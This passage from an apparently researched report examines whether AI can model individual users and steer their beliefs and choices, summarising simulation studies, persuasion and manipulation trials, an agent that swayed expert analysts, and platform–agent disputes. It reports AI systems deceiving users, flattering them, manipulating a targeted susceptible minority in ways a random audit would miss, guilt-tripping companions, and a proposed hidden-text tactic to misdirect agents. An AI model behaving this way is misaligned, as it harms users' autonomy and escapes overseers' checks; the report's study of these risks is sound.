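A user model has to cover those individual differences. In the best-known attempt to build such models, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their life and views. The researchers then gave a language model each person's full transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to answer questions as that person would.

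One test measured how well the model could infer personality from interviews that did not include a personality test. Its estimates of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, had a correlation of 0.78 with participants' own questionnaire results, where 1 would be a perfect match. After allowing for how consistently people answered the questionnaire, the correlation was 0.80. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.55, and one given a short paragraph the person had written about themselves reached 0.75.

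So a model can infer personality from a fairly small amount of ordinary language, but the people studied were deliberately describing themselves. An assistant that reads someone's mail would have far more text, but little of it would be about their character. It may learn little about a tenant, for example, from a letter asking the landlord to fix the boiler.

Park and colleagues also compared answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The simulations matched the person's answer 69% of the time, compared with 27% for guessing at random. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they gave the same answer only 81% of the time. The researchers divided 69% by 81% to get a "normalised accuracy" of 0.85. Simulations based on demographic facts alone reached 0.71, so the interview helped, but much of the accuracy was available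 without it.

The model still reached 0.79 when the researchers removed 80% of the interview transcript at random. It reached 0.83 when they replaced people's own words with a list of facts, so it was mainly using what people said, not how they said it. In the revised version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviews alone gave 0.83, survey answers alone 0.82 and both together 0.86, compared with 0.74 for demographics. Adding more of the same kind of information seems to bring smaller and smaller gains.

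### The average person in disguise

A simulation can look accurate even if it knows almost nothing about the individual, because people often give similar answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested for this by splitting every answer into two parts:

answer = average answer to that question + this person's deviation from it

If people rate a policy at 70 out of 100 on average and Ana rates it at 85, her deviation from the average is 15 points. A system that predicts 70 for everyone will usually be fairly close, even though it has no information about Ana. To show that it has learned something about Ana, a system has to predict that she will rate the policy 15 points above average.

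Ahn and colleagues applied this to predictions from four public datasets. The language models had received descriptions of each person, in some cases with hundreds of earlier survey answers. Their predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in people's deviations. Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate in all four datasets. One of them, Twin-2K-500, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the normalised accuracy of its simulations as 0.88, but Ahn and colleagues found that those simulations explained about 5% of the deviations.

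People's inconsistency explains only part of this failure. When participants answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable, so a perfect user model could have predicted it. Newer models did not do much better. On one dataset, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older GPT-4.1, and extra training on people's answers made predictions about individuals worse.

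Still, the models had learned something about each person. When Ahn and colleagues swapped the predictions between participants, the variation explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. The models did best on support for political policies, and on most other questions their predictions captured hardly anything specific to the individual. This is mildly reassuring about an assistant that sells insurance, since a person's politics are probably easier to guess than how they will weigh a premium against a deductible.

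Less reassuringly, a simple statistical method that could also learn from other participants' answers to the same questions explained two to three times as much of the variation as the language model did. The personal records therefore contained useful information that the language model missed, and a company with millions of customers could use both methods. Past behaviour was also far more informative than a profile. A person's earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of their stable, question-specific views, while the language model captured about 10%.

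Ahn and colleagues did not test Park's two-hour interviews, which may reveal more than survey records. But Park and colleagues measured accuracy on the answers themselves, not on the deviations, so their 0.85 does not show how well the simulations captured what set each person apart.

### Looking for a user model inside the machine

Researchers can also look for knowledge of people in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and trained linear probes, simple formulas that try to extract one piece of information from those numbers. Suppose Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. One probe could read where Maxi thought the chocolate was, and another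 where it really was. The models therefore represented his belief separately from the actual location, and evidence from other models suggested that larger ones did so more reliably.

Maxi is a character in a story. To find out whether a language model also represents the person typing, researchers would train probes on its internal activity during conversations with people whose age, mood or expertise they already knew, then test whether the probes could identify those traits in new conversations. The probes would need to do better than always guessing the most common answer. Even that would show only that the information was present. To learn whether the model used it, the researchers would have to change the internal activity and see whether the model's advice changed too.

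### What memory adds

Memory lets an assistant build on what it inferred about its user in earlier conversations. Dash and colleagues found many psychological details in donated ChatGPT memories, but these details were not necessarily accurate.

In Park's experiments with simulated people, a fifth of each interview, roughly 1,300 words, was enough to get most of the benefit. A regular user could easily write that much in a week, and more facts of the same kind may add little after that. Ahn's comparison with people's earlier answers suggests that a record of what someone did last time is much more useful. An insurance assistant that remembers its customer choosing the lowest premium two years running has better evidence than one with a long description of their personality.

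An assistant that carries out its user's choices gets such records automatically, while survey researchers rarely have anything similar. Their results may therefore underestimate what an assistant could learn from years of purchases and appointments, but nobody can tell by how much until someone tests predictions made from such data.

### From predicting a person to predicting a response

In the insurance example, a model might predict that most people overlook the deductible, which is a fact about averages. It might predict that this customer is more likely than most to choose the lowest premium, which is a fact about an individual. Or it might predict that he would choose the more expensive plan if he saw the cost of a bad year first, but not if he read a general warning. Only this last kind of prediction would let an AI choose how to steer him, so only this kind directly supports the fear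 of an AI that steers each person separately.

Strong evidence shows that language models can predict how people respond on average. Centaur predicts typical choices across many laboratory tasks, and the language models in Ahn's study were fairly good at predicting which questions would get high or low average answers. Language models can also predict individuals' responses better than chance, but usually not by much once the average response is subtracted.

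Most of the evidence about predicting responses to a chosen intervention comes from groups. Park and colleagues ran five experiments on both the participants and their simulations, each comparing people who had received different versions of a situation. The simulations correctly showed an effect in the four experiments where people did and none in the fifth, but they exaggerated the effects, and one difference was about nine times too large. Simulations based only on demographics, without the interviews, also showed the four real effects, but wrongly showed one in the fifth experiment. These results concern average responses, so they don't establish which person will respond to what.

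An individual's response to a message is hard to measure because nobody can see how the same person would have reacted to a different message at the same moment. A randomised trial could address this problem. For half the participants, a model would choose the message it predicted would work best on each person, while the other half would all get the message that works best on average. If the first group changed its choices more, that would show that the model's predictions about individuals were useful. None of the simulation studies described here made this comparison, though experiments on whether personalised messages persuade better come close.

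Another gap, according to *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), is that most studies that found simulations accurate used written answers to a fixed question in a structured setting. A conversation with an assistant is much less structured, because each message depends on the last and people may leave, ask a friend or change their minds. Better simulated people would let researchers study such conversations without manipulating real people, but a manipulator could also practise on the simulations.

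## Can AI use what it knows to change what people do?

Researchers can test whether knowing about a person helps an AI influence them by running the same model with and without that knowledge. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in 2025, includes this comparison. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom to talk to language models about politics. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model argued for it. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

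The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about nine points towards the model's position. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated separately how much several features of a model added to its effect.

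| What changed | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A model trained with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Training for persuasion | Two open models, with and without a system that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| The developer's own training | GPT-4o from March 2025 against GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Prompting | An instruction to use facts and evidence against "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
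| Personalisation | With and without information about the participant | 0.4 |

The persuasion training comes closest to the fear because it used predictions about people to influence them. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the far larger GPT-4o of August 2024. It added only 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the system less choice.

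Psychological techniques were less useful than facts. Moral reframing fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's own experiences. The model was less persuasive when prompted to use either technique than when simply prompted to be persuasive. The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

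Many of those claims were wrong. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but only 62% of those made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o when it was told to use facts. Falsehood didn't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make information up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. Still, a listener impressed by a long list of facts has little chance to check 25 of them in nine minutes, so it is doubtful whether such a conversation counts as persuasion in the strict sense.

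### Why personal data helped more in other trials

None of the personalisation methods Hackenburg and colleagues tried added more than 1 point. In some versions, the model received the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In others, its training also used nine facts about the participant, such as age, gender and party.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported a more worrying result in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In their trial, 900 people in the United States each debated a topic online for about ten minutes with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition just before and just after the debate. GPT-4 with personal data had 81% higher odds of increasing agreement than a human opponent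 without it. Without the data, GPT-4's advantage over people was too small to distinguish from chance, and having the data did not make human opponents more persuasive.

An 81% increase in odds is much smaller than it sounds. If two debaters each come out ahead half the time, raising one debater's odds by 81% means that debater comes out ahead 64% of the time. The figure doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true increase could plausibly have been anywhere from 26% to 161%. Because it compares GPT-4 with the data to a person without it, the 81% includes any advantage GPT-4 had even without the data.

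Differences in format may explain part of the disagreement. In a short debate with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, a lot depends on choosing the right argument at the start. In a free conversation, a model without a profile can learn what the person cares about along the way, so a profile helps less. The amount of data does not explain the disagreement, because the British models received at least as much as GPT-4 did.

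Another trial, by Matz and colleagues (2024), found that messages written to suit a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than messages that were not. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, cites this trial and suggests that researchers disagree about the effect of personalisation partly because they mean different things by the term.

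The British estimate is the most reliable for a political argument supported by a few personal facts, because it comes from a much larger sample and compares each model with itself. It also fits Ahn's finding that language models predict little of what sets one person apart from the average. But none of these trials tested a user model built up over years.

### From opinions to choices

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has since tested AI against stronger human competition, elite debaters who included four world champions, and found that AI was better at changing opinions. But choices matter more to this fear than opinions do, because people can move an opinion slider by 9 points and still vote, spend and behave exactly as before.

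Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants imaginary decisions about money, such as which product to buy, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each participant rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI agents, and then rated them again. One agent was neutral, another had a hidden aim of steering the person towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim and a set of psychological tactics.

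In the financial decisions, 62% of participants who talked to the manipulative agent shifted towards the harmful option, compared with 36% of those who talked to the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. The agent with the list of tactics did no better than the one with only the hidden aim, so either the tactics are less effective than people think or the model could already use them without the list. These are large effects, but the trial was small, the choices had no real consequences for participants, and nobody checked whether the shifts lasted.

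The DeepMind study was far larger and used real money. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Participants discussed a question with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or, in the control group, turned over information cards. The cards also favoured one side, so any extra effect in the Gemini group must come from the conversation and not from one-sided information.

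Researchers gave Gemini a covert goal in every conversation. In one condition they also told it to use particular manipulative techniques, while in the other they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. At the end of the session, participants said what they now believed and could commit, first in principle and then with money, to acting on it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports that the model could change both beliefs and behaviour, though the results differed between topics and between countries.

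Its most useful result for judging the fear is that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. A company that counts threats, guilt trips and false urgency in a model's replies may therefore miss a model that influences people by other means, or raise an alarm about one that uses these techniques often but has little influence.

People may follow an AI even when it makes no argument. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments with 3,132 participants, which Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro released in July 2026. Participants answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. Some saw AI suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. These people said "I don't know" much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the AI, while their confidence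 almost doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones made only a small difference.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) describes an experiment on people who should be hard to influence. Fifty professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming. All of them worked in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what.

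The analysts had to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should extend an advisory programme, which involved four choices of method. One was whether to measure a farm's productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Another was whether to assess all the farms in the cooperative or only those in the programme. Both options were defensible each time, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had to make the best honest case for its side without distorting the data, and to concede if the evidence went against it.

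Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's paper on the experiment, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, reports that the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The figure would have been about 50% if the agent had made no difference. An option's chance of being chosen rose by 72 percentage points, from 14% to 86%, when the coin came up in its favour. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives figures for the separate choices, ranging from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for how to measure productivity.

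Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for anything changed it in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and in 6% of those where it agreed. The paper puts the effect of disagreement at 53 points, which is consistent with those figures. This casts some doubt on one proposed remedy, asking experts for their opinion before the agent gives its own. Stating an opinion first isn't much of a safeguard if experts abandon it more than half the time when the agent disagrees, though a written record would at least show that it had changed.

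The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent leaned towards extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it leaned the other way. In the main analysis, this difference could have been chance (p = 0.069). By that stage the analysts had a numerical result and a threshold to compare it with, which left less room for judgement, but the result depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme from the agent's leanings alone. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time.

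Most of the analysts did not seem to notice the agent's influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had given them, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. About half felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. According to an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, people usually judge such influence by asking "Does it feel like AI is influencing me?", but that feeling was of little use to these analysts.

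TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's independence. The objection is fair for an individual analyst, who may have had good reasons for every choice. But there were equally good reasons for the opposite choice, and the analyst would probably have accepted them if the coin had landed the other way. People could inspect each argument, so the agent was persuading them in the ordinary sense, and its influence came from deciding which side they heard.

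This is why the experiment bears more directly on an AI intermediary than the political trials do. The analysts wanted to finish a job, not discuss their opinions, and the agent advising them was also writing the code and running the numbers. It influenced the final result through small technical choices, just as an insurance assistant might decide how to estimate next year's medical costs long before it recommends a plan. The agent had the same leaning with every analyst, so it didn't need a model of the user. This kind of steering requires only some skill in argument and a role in doing the work.

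The 86% figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately gave the agent strong leanings to make them measurable and chose questions with no right answer. They tested one model, Claude Opus 4.8, on one task that took about an hour. The agent may also have improved the work. Only 3 of the 50 analysts made serious errors of method, compared with 6 of the 11 who chose to do the task without AI. Those 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests why people would accept such an agent.

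### How training on approval can teach manipulation

In all these trials, someone told the AI what to argue for. Bengio and colleagues warn that training on users' ratings can teach an AI to manipulate people without being told to, because it also rewards answers that please people by misleading them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the process in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on approval from users simulated by another language model. In a booking task, the model learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. When giving personal advice, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted to hear that their habits were fine.

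They then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to this. The model learned to recognise those users from what they wrote and manipulate them, while it behaved well with nearly everyone else. Training on approval had therefore taught it to form a rough model of users and act on it. This behaviour would also be hard to detect, since a random sample of 50 conversations would include, on average, only one with a susceptible user. Mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, so the experiment shows that approval training can teach manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

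A real case followed within months, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company began to withdraw it three days later. In its account, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its tests hadn't caught the problem, and the users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. The company released it even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI also said that memory could make flattery worse in some cases.

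Flattery can also change what people do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who got answers without flattery. They also rated the answers higher and were more willing to use the AI again. A company that trained a model on those ratings would make it flatter users more.

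*Who's in Charge?* found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs or actions, which gives some reason to think that this happens outside experiments. Competition between companies could add to the pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose by 14%, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

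Developers can give less weight to ratings from the moment of use, or ask people again later. For the insurance assistant, that would mean asking after the first large medical bill as well as on the day of the sale. But later ratings are slower and more expensive to collect, and someone who never learns about a better plan will not rate the assistant lower for leaving it out.

### Do models try to persuade without being asked?

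There is less evidence here because most trials tell the model which outcome to push for. Even the milder condition in the DeepMind study gave Gemini a covert goal and let it choose only its methods.

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to everyday use in *Hidden Persuaders*. In the summer of 2024, 935 registered American voters had short conversations about the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. Nobody had asked the models to support either side, but models of that period tended to favour Joe Biden over Donald Trump when asked about them. After the conversation, about 20% of Trump's supporters had become less supportive of him. This doesn't show that the models were trying to achieve anything, since a leaning in their answers was enough to cause the shift.

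Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *DarkBench*, a set of 660 prompts that test whether a model will use "dark patterns", manipulative techniques such as favouring its own maker's products or encouraging the user to stay. The models they tested used them in about half the cases. The most common was "sneaking", in which a model changes the meaning of a text when a user has asked it only to rephrase or summarise it. An assistant that summarises someone's mail could influence them in this way without giving advice. The benchmark counts how often models use these patterns but doesn't measure whether they affect anyone.

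Companion apps provide the clearest example from real products. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 conversations in which a user said goodbye. In more than a third of them, the app replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty about leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people talking longer, often out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The effect on users is the same whether the companies asked for this behaviour or training produced it, and outsiders can't tell which happened.

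AI agents that analyze data also seem to have leanings that nobody gave them. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which agents received the same numbers, described as data about different subjects. The agents were free to reach their own conclusions, which shifted with the description towards what they already believed. Some of this is reasonable, because a Bayesian analyst, who combines new evidence with earlier beliefs, should demand more proof of a surprising claim. In some settings, though, the agents behaved more like motivated reasoners, choosing flawed methods that supported the expected answer.

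This makes the coin flip in Anthropic's experiment more realistic than it first appears. A commercial agent's leanings are not random, and every copy of the same model is likely to share them. Mediafax reports that the researchers worry that teams who believe they worked independently could reach the same conclusion because they all used the same model.

### From one conversation to a whole population

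A rough estimate of mass influence multiplies three quantities:

average change = effect on each person reached × share of people reached × share of the effect that lasts

The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. They start from an effect of 10 points on a 100-point opinion scale, close to the British average, and assume that 40% of it lasts a month.

| | Effect | Share reached | Share that lasts | Average change |
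|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign's chatbot texts voters | 10 points | 1.7% | 40% | 0.07 points |
| An assistant that half the population uses argues openly | 10 points | 50% | 40% | 2 points |
| The same assistant leans quietly | 1 point | 50% | 40% | 0.2 points |

The campaign reaches a share of people equal to the reply rate that Tadepalli reported from the 2026 midterms. Its average effect is tiny, as Simon's argument about attention implies. Reaching half the population would make the effect about 30 times larger, even if the campaign were no more persuasive. The 0.4 points that personalisation added in the British trial would raise each result by about 4%.

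An assistant that argued openly for one party would probably lose many of its users. The last row therefore uses a tenth of the effect, the ratio Kalla found for quiet argument. The result is still three times that of the campaign. It may be too low, because an assistant can repeat its message every day, before the effect fades.

The calculation leaves out how other people respond. If two popular assistants influenced their users in opposite directions, the average change could be zero. Friends, journalists and rival campaigns would also counter an assistant's influence, unless it kept what they said from its users.

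AI can affect choices much more than opinions, because a purchase doesn't fade the way a change of opinion can. Suppose 1,000 households are choosing between two insurance plans that suit them equally well, and would normally split evenly. Half ask an assistant that favours one plan, and they follow it as often as the analysts followed their agent. Of those 500 households, 430 choose the favoured plan, as do 250 of the other 500, so the plan gets 680 customers instead of 500. If only 5% of households asked the assistant, the plan would get 518.

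Real customers may follow an assistant less often than the analysts did, especially when one plan is plainly better for them. Or they may follow it more often, since they know less about insurance than the analysts knew about statistics. In either case, the assistant would not have to change anyone's mind about anything they cared about. Both plans were equally good for each household, so no household would have grounds for complaint, and only the insurer that lost 180 customers would have a reason to investigate.

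## How much of digital life already passes through AI?

The insurance calculation assumed that half of all households would ask an assistant. Whether an AI could move a real market this way depends on how many people use one for such decisions and how easily they can bypass it.

### Four degrees of mediation

An AI can come between a person and a digital service to four degrees.

| Degree | In the insurance example | What the person still does |
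|---|---|---|
| AI summarises | It condenses the insurer's letters | Reads the summary, can open the letters, chooses a plan |
| AI recommends | It produces a shortlist of three plans | Chooses one and signs up |
| AI acts with approval | It fills in the application and waits | Says yes or no |
| AI acts alone | It changes the plan each year under a standing instruction | Finds out afterwards |

A person who reads an AI summary still makes every decision, even though the summary can leave something out, whereas an AI that acts alone can commit someone to a contract they have never seen.

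AI summaries probably reach the most people, mainly through search engines. *When Search Becomes The Answer* (2026), an article by the Turkish law firm BASEAK, describes Google's two versions. AI Overviews puts a summary among the search results, and AI Mode answers in a conversation. For *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. It found that 58% of them made at least one search that produced a summary, but only 18% of all searches produced one. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to a results page with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to one without. The type of question may explain some of that gap, since a simple question needs no further reading. The figures are probably higher now, because Google has brought these features to more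 countries.

Recommendations are harder to count. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, reports that 700 million people a week, about a tenth of the world's adults, were using ChatGPT by July 2025. Only about 2% of messages concerned products to buy, so a person can use an assistant every day and hardly ever ask it what to buy. But users sent 18 billion messages a week, so that share still amounts to roughly 360 million messages about shopping.

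Companies mostly publicise the availability of assistants that can act for users, rather than how much people use them. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says that 60% of users in the European Union have an Android device. That figure limits how many could use an assistant built into Android, but it doesn't show how many ask one to do something like book a taxi. Apple chose to launch iOS 27 in the EU without its new Siri AI, according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026). MacRumors also reports that in November 2026 Google gave Gemini the ability to operate apps, files and websites on a Mac while the owner does something else. ChatGPT's thinking models spread slowly, which is a reason not to treat such launches as evidence of use.

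Requests to AI browsers show some of what people delegate when they can. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) examined requests to the agent in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Productivity tasks, learning and research together made up 57% of the requests. The two largest narrower categories, help with courses and shopping for goods, together made up only 22%. The users were early adopters of one product, so the shares may be quite different in a wider population.

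The clearest evidence of people letting an AI act alone comes from programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, found that new users of Claude Code let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. This fits the worry that people stop checking as they come to trust an agent. But programmers can test the result and undo most mistakes, unlike somebody who has switched insurer.

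### How an agent reaches a service

An AI agent can use a website much as a person does. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how Perplexity's Comet browser does this on Amazon. Comet runs on the user's computer and loads an Amazon page. Its agent takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to go next. The agent needs the user's permission to see the screen and to act in the user's logged-in accounts. Amazon doesn't have to provide anything, but it can forbid agents in its terms of use or try to detect and block them.

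The company behind such a browser can see a great deal. In November 2026 two users sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet sent it the full address of every page they visited even after they had switched off access to their browsing history. One had used Comet for online banking and the other to research legal strategy in a child custody case, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. International Business Times UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* notes that an address may contain search terms, and that the complaint doesn't establish that Perplexity built profiles from the data. No court has ruled on the allegations.

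A second way in is an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The service decides who gets a key, what they may request and what they pay, so it can block access by withdrawing the key or raising the price.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives AI applications a standard way to connect to outside tools and data. Connecting ten assistants to fifty services could take 500 separate integrations without a standard, but only 60 with one, because each assistant and each service adds support for it once. A service that supports MCP publishes a list of things an assistant can do, and usually asks the user to sign in and grant access. A service can also choose not to support MCP, or leave some actions off its list. An airline, for example, might let assistants search for flights but make customers request refunds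 themselves.

The phone's operating system offers the widest access, because all the apps run on it. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) reports that a European order will let certified assistants on Android read and draft email, manage the calendar, read and send text messages, place calls, and operate other apps in the background by imitating taps and typing. With the user's consent, any assistant will also receive continuous input from the microphone, camera, screen and location sensors. These permissions come close to those that Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar imagined for their digital concierge.

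### Why platforms would resist

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* that large platforms have strong reasons to keep such agents out. They define a superplatform as the main gateway to a wide range of other people's goods or information, such as Google for web search or Amazon for shopping. It earns money by deciding what users see and selling the most prominent positions to advertisers. It also records what users do, which improves its recommendations and advertising.

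An agent threatens both the platform's advertising income and its knowledge of customers. It can pick the cheapest suitable kettle without looking at the sponsored ones, and the platform then learns only that somebody's agent bought a kettle. The agent's maker learns what the customer asked for, what they rejected and why. Sellers may in time pay that company, instead of the platform, for a good position. Stocker and Lehr likewise expect some advertising money to move from websites to AI developers, which would create new shadow principals.

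Lin and colleagues consider three ways a platform could respond. It can build its own agent, but Amazon's can only shop and Uber's can only order rides, while a traveller wants one agent to arrange a flight, a hotel and a car. It can restrict or charge for its API, as Google, X and Reddit have done, but this doesn't stop an agent that reads the screen. Or it could sabotage agents by adding text or images to its pages that people overlook but that confuse an agent, making it click around pointlessly or choose a promoted product.

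A platform would find it difficult to sabotage a rival's agent by altering its own pages. It doesn't know how the agent works or what the agent's user has asked for, and it often can't tell agents from people, so everyone would get the altered page. A change subtle enough for customers to miss may also be too weak to disrupt many different agents.

One good objection to the argument is that platforms hold years of data that a new agent lacks, so they may be able to keep their customers without fighting the agent. Another is that the two could cooperate, with the agent finding the product and the platform handling payment and delivery. Lin and colleagues reply that agents will gather data as people use them, and that companies can cooperate over delivery while competing over who ranks the products. They accept that sabotage is only a possible outcome, and they don't assume that an agent's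 maker will serve users any better than a platform does.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the best test of this argument so far. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Comet entered customers' accounts without authorisation and that Perplexity disguised it as a human user. Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity as saying that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements. Lin and colleagues describe almost exactly this conflict.

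On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Comet's agent from Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that Comet's agent is a tool and that its user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability, as McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

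The court did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, pointed out that this leaves users exposed, because they are the ones who agreed to the terms. He also expected courts to look more closely at how much the software's maker does, but saw no clear line at which the maker becomes responsible.

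Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. It then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also just begun to block Meta's new assistant, Muse, telling shoppers that an unauthorised agent broke the terms they had agreed to. In the latest ruling, a federal judge dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon pursue its claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads, as Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported on 1 December.

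Amazon has therefore resisted, as Lin and colleagues predicted, but openly and through the courts rather than by sabotage. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself but was still able to block it, so agents that read the screen may be easier to detect than Lin and colleagues thought.

Amazon's motives are harder to establish. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's objection that Muse appears to store customers' login details, which would be a reasonable security concern. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, and with this objection it is defending its control over what customers see. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair to Amazon, but customers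 who can use only Amazon's own assistant on its site lose the main benefit of an agent, which is that it works everywhere.

### European orders on access

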